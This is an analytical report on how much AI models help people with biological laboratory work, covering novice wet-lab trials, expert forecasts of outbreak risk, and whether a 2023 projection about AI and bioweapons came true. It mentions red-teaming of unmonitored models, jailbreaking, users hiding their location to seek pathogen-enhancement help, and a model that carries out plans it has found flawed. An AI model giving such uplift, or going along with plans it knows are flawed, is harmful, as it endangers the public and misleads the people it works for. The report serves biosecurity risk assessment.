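The strongest evidence about wrong advice comes from Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, who reconstructed what participants in the Active Site trial had done, concentrating on DNA assembly. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock list and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

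Under the trial's original scoring, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them made the correct product, so the obstacle appeared to be manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore read the participants' notebooks to see what each had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of DNA assembly | People in the model group | Share of the previous stage |
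|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made the correct product | 12 | 41% |

More than half of the people who requested materials therefore had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Among those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with the 21% that the original scoring implied.

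If correct advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they too had succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people would have made the product, or 32% of the group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the bench work. If the others had succeeded only half as often, the figure would be about 24%. The control group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratios would be about 1.75 and 1.3. Correct advice on this one decision could therefore have turned a null result into a noticeable benefit, though a smaller one than the gain on computer tasks.

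The notebooks show which materials people used, but they don't prove that a model caused each wrong choice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with unworkable plans would have failed at the bench anyway. But their analysis shows that the low completion rate is poor evidence that manual skill is an insurmountable barrier, because so many failures had another sufficient cause.

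### What better models would change

Better models should give fewer wrong answers, and on this task they already do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. Torres has noticed that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences.

The problem remains for at least some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested five current AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received the records that the laboratory had at the time and had to choose what to do next. Graders compared its answer with 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well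 but rarely chose the right next experiment.

These scores are biased downward because the team reworked any task that a model solved too easily. A laboratory's actual decision also isn't always the only good one. But Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to reveal that the agents had the relevant knowledge. Someone who knows what to point out can therefore get much more from these agents than someone who doesn't, so high scores on knowledge tests are a poor guide to how much help a novice will receive.

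The last few points of accuracy matter a great deal to people who can't spot errors. Suppose a project depends on 20 separate pieces of advice, and any wrong one ruins it. If the advice is 90% accurate, a person who follows all of it has a 12% chance of receiving no wrong answers. If it is 99% accurate, the chance is 82%. The same improvement would look like a small gain on a nearly saturated benchmark. The example exaggerates, since many mistakes are recoverable, but it shows why laboratory success could rise quickly after test scores had stopped rising.

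Better models should also partly make up for users' lack of skill with them. The 2026 models handled badly worded questions better than earlier models did, and a model could prompt a beginner to send a photograph they hadn't thought to include. Users will probably also improve with experience.

Lack of manual skill is the obstacle that better advice is least likely to remove. A model can't practise for someone or make cells grow faster. But its advice can reduce how much practice people need by helping them identify what went wrong, which may be why the model group succeeded at cell culture sooner. How much practice this could save is unknown, because no trial has measured novices' technique separately from the quality of the advice they received.

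The share of a benchmark gain that carries over to laboratory work is therefore unlikely to stay at one-fifth. It should rise while wrong advice is the main problem, then level off or even fall once most of the remaining failures come from poor technique. We can't tell from current evidence when that change would happen.

### Sequences of steps

Small gains can compound over a long procedure. If a model makes a person 1.2 times as likely to succeed at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A 1.2-fold gain on one step would be hard to detect in most trials. The 1.25-fold gain in cell culture, for example, was not statistically significant among 153 people. Null results on separate steps are therefore compatible with a large effect on the whole procedure.

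A bottleneck has the opposite effect. If one of the five steps has a 5% success rate and models don't improve it, the whole procedure can't succeed more than 5% of the time, even if the other four steps become certain. This limit doesn't show in early growth. If the other four steps each succeed half the time, the full procedure succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and a 1.2-fold gain on each of those steps roughly doubles the rate, to 0.65%. A forecaster who saw several such doublings might project a success rate of 20% or 40%, which the bottleneck makes impossible.

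The meaning of the 5% also matters. If it is the chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. If it means that one person in twenty can do the step and the rest can't, extra attempts don't help. Better advice could still help in the second case if it teaches people something they would not have learned by trying again.

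Multiplying published success rates can also give a badly wrong answer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. For the control group, multiplying 55%, 18% and 12% gives about 1.2%, or about one of its 76 members, but five (6.6%) completed all three.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct result only if each rate describes people who have already completed the earlier tasks. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so multiplying by the 55% counts the cell culture failures twice. Without the 55%, the product is about 2.2%, still only a third of the true figure.

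The rest of the gap exists because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task, as the counts behind the published percentages show.

| Step | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Of those, produced a virus | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 1.23 |
| Of those, also assembled DNA | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0.51 |
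| Completed all three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

In the control group, 56% of the people who produced a virus also succeeded at DNA assembly, compared with 18% of the whole group, probably because some participants were more able or more persistent than others. Dropouts also strengthen the correlation between tasks, because the trial counted them as not having finished, and somebody who left in the second week had little chance at any task.

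The model group was ahead on the first two rows but fell behind on the third, with four people out of fourteen against five out of nine in the other group. Differences that large often occur by chance in groups this small. The table therefore supports the view that models gave modest help through much of the sequence, and that the primary result of 0.79 mostly reflects either bad luck at the end or wrong advice about DNA assembly.

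Clustering also changes how gains on single steps combine. Imagine a procedure with three steps, where 10% of people are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other 90% succeed at each step 10% of the time. About 5.2% of people complete all three steps, and nearly all of them are skilled. Suppose a model doubles the less skilled group's success rate on each step, to 20%, and doesn't help the skilled group. The average success rate on a step rises from 17% to 26%, or 1.53-fold. Completions rise only from 5.2% to 5.8%, because people who succeed at each step 20% of the time still rarely complete all three. Multiplying the average gain over three steps would give a rise of about 3.6-fold.

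If the model keeps improving and the less skilled group's success rate on each step reaches 50%, the completion rate rises to about 16%. With a success rate of 80% on each step, it rises to 51%. To project the success of a long procedure, a forecaster therefore needs a record of which people succeeded at which steps, as well as the average success rate for each step.

### Trained scientists

The wet-lab trials have mostly tested novices, and several of the obstacles those novices faced should matter less to trained scientists. A scientist already has the manual skills, knows which details to give a model, and is more likely to notice a bad answer. In the example with 20 pieces of advice, someone who follows advice that is 90% accurate has a 12% chance of avoiding every error, but catching half of the wrong answers raises that chance to 36%.

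Scientists might also benefit sooner than novices, because a virologist who lacks one specialised skill can benefit from a model that is good at just that skill, while a novice needs one that is good at everything the project involves. If this is right, novice trials will detect uplift only after some scientists have had it for a while, and a null result among novices is weak evidence that scientists get no uplift.

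Scientists may not gain more in every case, because many already know what they would learn from the model. If they succeed at a routine technique 90% of the time, even a perfect model can raise that rate by only a factor of 1.1. They would then benefit mostly in unfamiliar work or by saving time. Evidence from paper exercises is consistent with this. In Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, according to Hindustan Times, models helped biologists work much faster and write better protocols, though every protocol still contained critical errors.

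The size of each group matters too. Doubling the odds of success adds about 17 successes for every 100 scientists who start at 50%, but only about 6 for every 100 novices who start at 6.6%. Novices still account for most of the additional successes if more than about three of them try for every scientist who does.

No one appears to have published a randomized wet-lab trial of trained scientists with and without AI models. Such a trial would be harder to design than one with novices, because experts range from new postdoctoral researchers to professors with 20 years' experience, who may need very different help. One solution is to give each scientist two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and vary the order. Each scientist's results with a model can then be compared with their own results without one, much as in the computer study of ten novices.

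The closest public evidence comes from laboratory work that OpenAI reported in December 2025. Its GPT-5 model suggested changes to a standard, harmless DNA-cloning procedure. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested these and gave the results back to the model, which suggested further changes. The best version was about 79 times as efficient as the original, but the work was not an uplift trial.

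The 79-fold gain in efficiency shows that a model's suggestions can work in the laboratory when skilled people carry them out. But it can't be compared with the risk ratios from novice trials, because it compares two versions of a procedure rather than two groups of people. If the original procedure already gave scientists enough of the product, making it 79 times as efficient wouldn't help any more of them succeed. The result also doesn't show how much the same scientists would have improved the procedure without the model.

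This result contrasts with the low scores on LabBench, where even newer models rarely chose the right next experiment. One likely reason is that the cloning work gave the model a single number to improve and repeated feedback from experiments, while the LabBench agents had to decide which question to ask next and received no results before committing to an answer. Models may therefore help scientists refine a working procedure before they can reliably guide a project whose next step is unclear.

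## From laboratory success to outbreak risk

If better models let more people succeed in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak would rise, but probably by a smaller factor. Most people who gained the ability would never want to use it, and anyone who did would still need money, materials, time and a way to avoid detection. Researchers can't test those steps by experiment, so they estimate them from past attacks and the judgement of experts and experienced forecasters.

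### What lies between skill and an outbreak

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, wrote the steps as a multiplication for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. He began with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. He multiplied it by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people.

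Righetti assumes that the groups differ greatly in how likely their members are to want to cause harm. If everyone were equally likely to, doubling the laboratory success rate would double the risk. The table gives his central estimates before any further help from AI, counting people as "able" if they could manage both the laboratory work and the other steps. The last column is the product of the two before it.

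| Group | Able people worldwide | Attempts per million able people per year | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Others | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 171,000 | | about 0.010 |

Biologists with doctorates are about 13% of capable people but account for about two-thirds of the expected attempts. Across all groups, one attempt is expected per century. Righetti gives each attempt about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly risk is about 0.2%. When he varies every estimate in his full simulation, the result is 0.15%.

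He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and that it also helped with planning. The number of able people rose 11-fold, but the risk rose only about sevenfold, to 1.0% a year, because most of the newly able people came from groups in which very few would try. The sevenfold rise also assumes that people in those groups would become twice as likely to try, which has some logic, since people are more inclined to attempt something they expect to work. Without that assumption, the rise would be roughly fourfold.

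Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, a proportional increase close to Righetti's. Neither he nor the reviewers were confident about the level of risk. His 90% range for the risk after uplift runs from 0.15% to 13%.

Mid-2025 models probably gave less help than Righetti had in mind. In the Active Site trial, the 95% range for the difference in success rates extended to only 6.9 percentage points in the models' favour, and participants worked on separate, simplified tasks. However, they had eight weeks, whereas his threshold allows three months.

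The extra month matters because many people give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend one month on such a project, about 32% would spend three months, 16% would spend six and 8% would spend a year. He drew on studies of bomb plots and other terrorist planning, and checked the result against how long people keep to diets and gym memberships. By these estimates, a model that cut a year's work to six months would double the number who lasted to the end, even if it made nobody more skilful. Risk could then rise by more than a trial of fixed length suggests. The model group's faster progress in cell culture may therefore matter for risk, even though its completion rate was no higher.

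The share of people who would try is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Public records are incomplete. For one well-known poison, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Experts' estimates can also be too high. Some experts he surveyed gave rates as high as 100 attempts a year per million biologists with doctorates. That rate would mean 15 attempts a year among the 150,000 such biologists in his model, far more than the historical record suggests. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and treated the survey as an upper bound.

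AI companies can see what people ask, which gives them a new source of evidence about intent. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The figure counts suspicious requests rather than attempts, and it leaves out anyone whom Anthropic failed to notice or who used another company's model. But a consistent count over several years might show whether interest is growing.

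A group that manages to make a weapon may still fail to use it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to produce biological agents, then killed 14 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Transformer, the attack could have killed hundreds, but the cult released the agent much less effectively than it had planned. SecureBio's Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side, where most AI evaluations concentrate. Laboratory trials will understate models' effect on risk if models turn out to be better at planning than at laboratory advice, and overstate it if most plots fail at a stage where models are no use.

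### A forecast that came true too early

A researcher can also ask people for the final probability instead of estimating each factor. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in two surveys. The first, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

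Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 hypothetical AI results, supposing that researchers had found that result in the first three months of 2026. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
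| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, the median risk is slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than for one in which a model had merely done well on a written test. This is surprising, because the first world ought to be much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, since a median of 46 answers to such a hard question is imprecise. Or respondents may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI had advanced quickly in many other ways. Either way, the forecasts are too coarse to show that one ability is more dangerous than another.

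The safeguards row assumes that developers keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). It also assumes that major economies require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk in the median forecast. The 0.4% describes the influenza scenario, so it isn't an estimate of how safeguards would change the 1.5%, although news reports have conflated the two.

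The size of that reduction is also a judgement about measures working as intended in many countries at once. According to Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Governments have started on screening. A *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire reports new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These rules may partly meet the survey's condition, which also included other economies and the AI models themselves.

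The experts did much worse on timing. The median respondent thought models would not match the top virology team until after 2030. According to TIME, the institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, and SecureBio announced in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

That error makes the forecasters look worse at judging the speed of AI than they perhaps were. A forecaster who starts from an outdated score will predict too late a date even with a perfect estimate of the growth rate, and SecureBio had not yet published its scores, so respondents didn't know how close models already were. By October 2024, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33.6%, well above the average individual expert, though a top team is a harder standard.

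### Predicting the laboratory trial

The institute's second study collected expert forecasts that researchers could check against a real result, which is rare in this field. Before anyone knew the outcome of the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Group (median forecast) | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
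|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated the success rates, although the panel as a whole came closer than the trial's designers, who had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%.

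Chance could explain the panel's error for the internet-only group, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with the forecast rate of 12%. The error for the model group is harder to attribute to chance, because four successes among 77 people suggest a true rate between about 2% and 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The panel also clearly overestimated uplift in percentage points, because its forecast of 15 points lies well outside the trial's range. But its forecast ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show that the panel was wrong about how many times more likely novices would be to succeed with the model.

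The choice of measure also affects which group did best. Superforecasters were closest on the two success rates, and virologists were furthest away, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Yet the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from models, and their ratio of 1.3 was almost the same as the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and they found no clear difference between them in any significance test. The ranking held in more than three-quarters of the repeated samples they drew from the data, so it is plausible but far from certain.

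People often overestimate an experiment's effect. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts covering 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. These projects were in social science, so the size of the error may not carry over to laboratory biology. But the direction is the same, which is a reason to lower an expert's estimate of uplift in the next trial before using it in a projection.

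In the two institute studies, the first panel underestimated progress on a benchmark, and the second overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Someone who corrected only for the first error might move every forecast date earlier, which would make the second error worse. Both errors may come from the belief that matching top virologists on a test takes nearly the same ability as guiding a novice through laboratory work. People who believe this will expect models to match the virologists late, and to become able to guide novices at about the same time.

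### How the trial changed views of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, none of whom was a virologist, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

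The forecasters' answers also moved closer together. The trial may explain some of this, but people who see others' views tend to move towards them whether or not those views are right. The study cannot separate the two influences, so agreement among the forecasters is weak evidence of accuracy.

The respondents cut their forecasts of what novices could do by notably more than they cut their forecasts of outbreak risk. They also expected a large uplift to raise outbreak risk by a smaller factor than novice success. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, they gave a median forecast of 0.7% for outbreak risk, a little more than double the starting figure.

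The panel also estimated the risk at two other success rates. The median was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did. Together with the 0.7% estimate at 25%, these points lie close to a straight line, with every extra 10 percentage points of novice success adding between 0.2 and 0.24 percentage points of yearly risk. Extending the line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate does not come from novices. This makes sense because the definition includes accidental releases from laboratories, and states and trained scientists could also cause an outbreak.

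### The growth rate hidden in the forecasts

A forecaster who accepts that line still needs to know how fast novices will improve. The respondents' median forecast was that, if researchers repeated the trial with the latest models, the model group would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Converting these success rates to odds gives a yearly growth rate that can be compared with the benchmarks. A success rate of 7% is odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075, and a rate of 11% is odds of about 0.124, which is 1.64 times as high. Over four years, the odds therefore grew by about 13% a year (1.13⁴ ≈ 1.64), and at that pace they would take more than five years to double. On the virology benchmark, the odds of success grew by 40% to 150% a year, depending on the period and on who ran the test.

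The panel's forecast is plausible. If benchmark odds double every year and a little under a fifth of the gain carries over to the laboratory, laboratory odds will grow by about 13% a year. Comparing the 2025 computer-based and laboratory trials gives a similar share, roughly one-fifth. The forecasters probably didn't do this calculation, but they may have drawn the same lesson from seeing strong test scores alongside a null result.

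The forecast will be too low if the share rises. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which is a reason to expect the share to rise, at least for a while. The panel expects a novice success rate of 11% in 2030, which corresponds on its line to a yearly outbreak risk of about 0.4%. If the odds of novice success instead doubled every year from the 5.2% observed in mid-2025, the success rate would be about 30% by mid-2028 and the risk about 0.8%. At the panel's growth rate, the success rate would not reach the fivefold scenario's 25% until about 2038.

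The middle half of forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, which is better read as agreement about the true rate than as confidence about the outcome. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes falls in that range, and its probability would be about 18% if the true rate were 7%. A repeat that produced three or nine successes would be only weak evidence against the panel's forecasts.

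### Why the 1.5% does not simply apply now

The 1.5% figure is not necessarily the current risk, even though o3 met the condition attached to it. TIME reported the first study under a headline suggesting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, said more cautiously that near-term AI abilities "could meaningfully increase the risk".

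The 1.5% is the yearly risk the median expert expected to estimate after learning one fact, that models match the top virologists. By the time of the second survey's follow-up, forecasters had also learned other facts, including the null result of the Active Site trial, which used models of o3's generation. Suppose an expert thinks that if models match the top virologists, there is a 50% chance that they also greatly help novices in the laboratory, which would make the yearly risk 2.7%, and a 50% chance that they don't, which would leave it at 0.3%. The average is 1.5%. If a perfect trial then shows that the models don't help much, this expert should return to 0.3%, which doesn't contradict the earlier forecast.

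An expert who expected models to match the top team in the 2030s probably imagined much more capable systems in general. When a model passed the test years early, this was partly evidence that AI was advancing quickly. It was also partly evidence that the test was easier for models than the expert had thought, which makes passing it less alarming.

The later panel somewhat supports this reading. The institute began the study after Active Site approached it in August 2025, four months after SecureBio announced o3's score. The median risk was again 0.3%, although this panel used a wider definition of an outbreak that included economic damage, which if anything should have raised the estimate. But the respondents were different people, and panels can differ a good deal. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reported that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally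 gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The second panel therefore can't show that the original experts changed their minds. Asking the same people again would be a much better test, and TIME reported that the institute planned to do so.

The 0.3% figure also has a weakness as an estimate of today's risk, because the trial behind the second round of forecasts tested novices using mid-2025 models, while much of the danger may come from trained people using newer ones. If a repeat with 2026 models found a large effect, the original experts' reasons for forecasting 1.5% would become relevant again, though the second panel forecast only 0.7% for a fivefold uplift.

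Waiting to see whether an outbreak happens won't settle the matter either. At a risk of 0.3% a year, the chance of a year without an outbreak is 99.7%, and at 1.5% it is 98.5%. Each year without an outbreak favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.012. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would need about 57 such years before judging the lower one twice as likely as the higher. The forecasts of laboratory success are much easier to check. If a quarter of novices with models completed the core tasks in the next trial, the result would show within a year or so of the forecast that the panel's 7% was clearly wrong.

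## How the two-to-three-year projection of 2023 turned out

A claim about what models will be able to do by a given date should be quicker to check than an estimate of yearly outbreak risk, because it would take decades of observation to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. The best-known claim of this kind dates from 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might supply all the knowledge that someone planning a biological attack would lack. The two-year mark was 25 July 2025 and the three-year mark was 25 July 2026, so the full period has now passed.

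### What Amodei claimed

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, explained that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to systems two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", if developers and governments did not put appropriate safeguards in place. This could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

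He described an ability and did not predict that anyone would use it, so the absence of an attack by July 2026 isn't evidence against his projection.

The claim lost its qualifications as it spread. The hearing record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Amodei left out the condition about safeguards when he spoke, although he went on to mention the safeguards Anthropic had added to its own models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written version, had already told the hearing that several witnesses "put the timeline at two years" and that it might be shorter. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reported a fear of new bioweapons "in as little as two years". Anyone who judged the projection by the press version would have stopped counting a year too early.

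### The evidence behind it

The projection came out of six months of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a system. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which appeared the day after the hearing. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the monitoring and enforcement tools Anthropic used on its public models.

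The experts found that the model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers often in some areas but rarely in most. Anthropic concluded that such models could speed up a malicious person's work and enable some tasks that the person could not do with the internet alone. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected the risks to become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more".

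The post gives two reasons for expecting growth, but neither shows how fast it would be. Larger models had done better than smaller ones, and access to tools would probably make models more capable. Anthropic had also built quantitative tests, but it published no scores because it considered the details too sensitive, and Amodei offered senators private briefings instead. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it left outsiders unable to check either the starting level or the growth rate.

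The growth rates in the testimony are for the inputs used to train a model. Amodei suggested measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, which compounds to 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three.

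That range is very wide. More seriously, nothing published connected a given amount of training to a given number of missing steps. A model with 400 times the power might fill in all of them or only a few more. To connect the two, someone would have had to measure how much help models gave across several generations. Anthropic recommended this in 2023, calling for repeated measurements of how much models speed people up compared with a search engine, but the projection was made before that series of measurements existed.

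Amodei also left several terms undefined. The people who would gain the ability might be undergraduates, trained biologists, or groups with enough money to hire specialists. A model might "fill in" a step by answering correctly once in ten attempts or nearly every time. A "substantial risk" might be 10% or 60%. It is also unclear whether the missing pieces were only knowledge. If they were, a novice's failure in the lab despite perfect advice would not be evidence against the claim. But he also spoke of the technical capability to conduct an attack, which takes more than knowledge.

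### What the 2025 decisions rested on

In May 2025, two months before the window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company's policy requires these protections for any model that can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections but could not rule it out, and that it might later return to weaker ones.

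Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on written tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much as the control group. That was about half the fivefold increase that Anthropic had set as a sign of significant risk. (The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold increase would have meant a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale went above 100%.)

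Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had largely made it beforehand. After releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to get practice in running them. So Opus 4 would probably have received them under a wide range of test results.

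OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, also as a precaution. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, its label for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

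A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is describing its own confidence. Suppose a developer will go without stronger safeguards only if it is 95% sure that a model lacks the ability. It must then add them as soon as it puts the chance of that ability above 5%, so its announcement is consistent with a 6% chance or a 90% chance. Developers can also reach this point just because models now score too high on the older tests for those tests to provide reassurance.

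### What changed in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without extra safeguards. Anthropic now used the name CB-1 for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The company found it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, but would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

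The classification of Mythos 5 rested mainly on the judgement of expert testers, the model's general strength, and Anthropic's failure to rule out CB-1 for weaker models. Its test scores had not jumped. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview two months earlier. On the two long virology tasks it scored 0.77 and 0.91, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and 0.94. Anthropic attributed the lower score on the first task to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and didn't think the model had become less able.

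The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is much higher. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

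The strongest evidence for that came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

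If generalists and specialists were equally good when using the model, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's reading. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have been ahead without it, or by how much.

Two weaknesses counted most against classifying Mythos 5 as CB-2. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to carry out flawed plans instead of challenging them, even when it had detected the flaws. Nobody had tested its biological designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not say whether they would work.

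On 24 July 2026, the day before the window closed, Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5, which it again treated as CB-1 but not CB-2. It went slightly further on 1 September, 38 days after the window closed. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model has CB-1 capabilities, explaining that it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". This is the closest either company has come to affirming the 2023 projection.

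Anthropic may be slow to produce further evidence on this point. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company already accepts CB-1 for several models, so its assessment now concentrates on whether models can replace or accelerate experts. That focus is sensible for safety, but it leaves less effort for the question that would settle Amodei's claim.

### The case that the projection came true

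Amodei warned of a substantial risk, and by the time he had specified, two leading developers could not rule it out. That is close to what he literally said. Whatever the model later proves able to do, the risk is substantial if informed people with full access to it think it may well be able to help novices make a weapon.

The trend also went the way he expected. RAND's study, which used models from 2023, found that the models gave no measurable benefit to teams planning an attack. In 2025 trials with a similar design, people with Claude wrote much better plans than people without it, and Anthropic described the change as a clearer warning sign.

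The projection's timing also looks good if Anthropic's own judgement is the test. By September 2026, the company was prepared to write that a model had the ability. That was five weeks later than projected, a trivial error over three years. The alternative Anthropic had rejected was five years or more, which would have meant July 2028 at the earliest.

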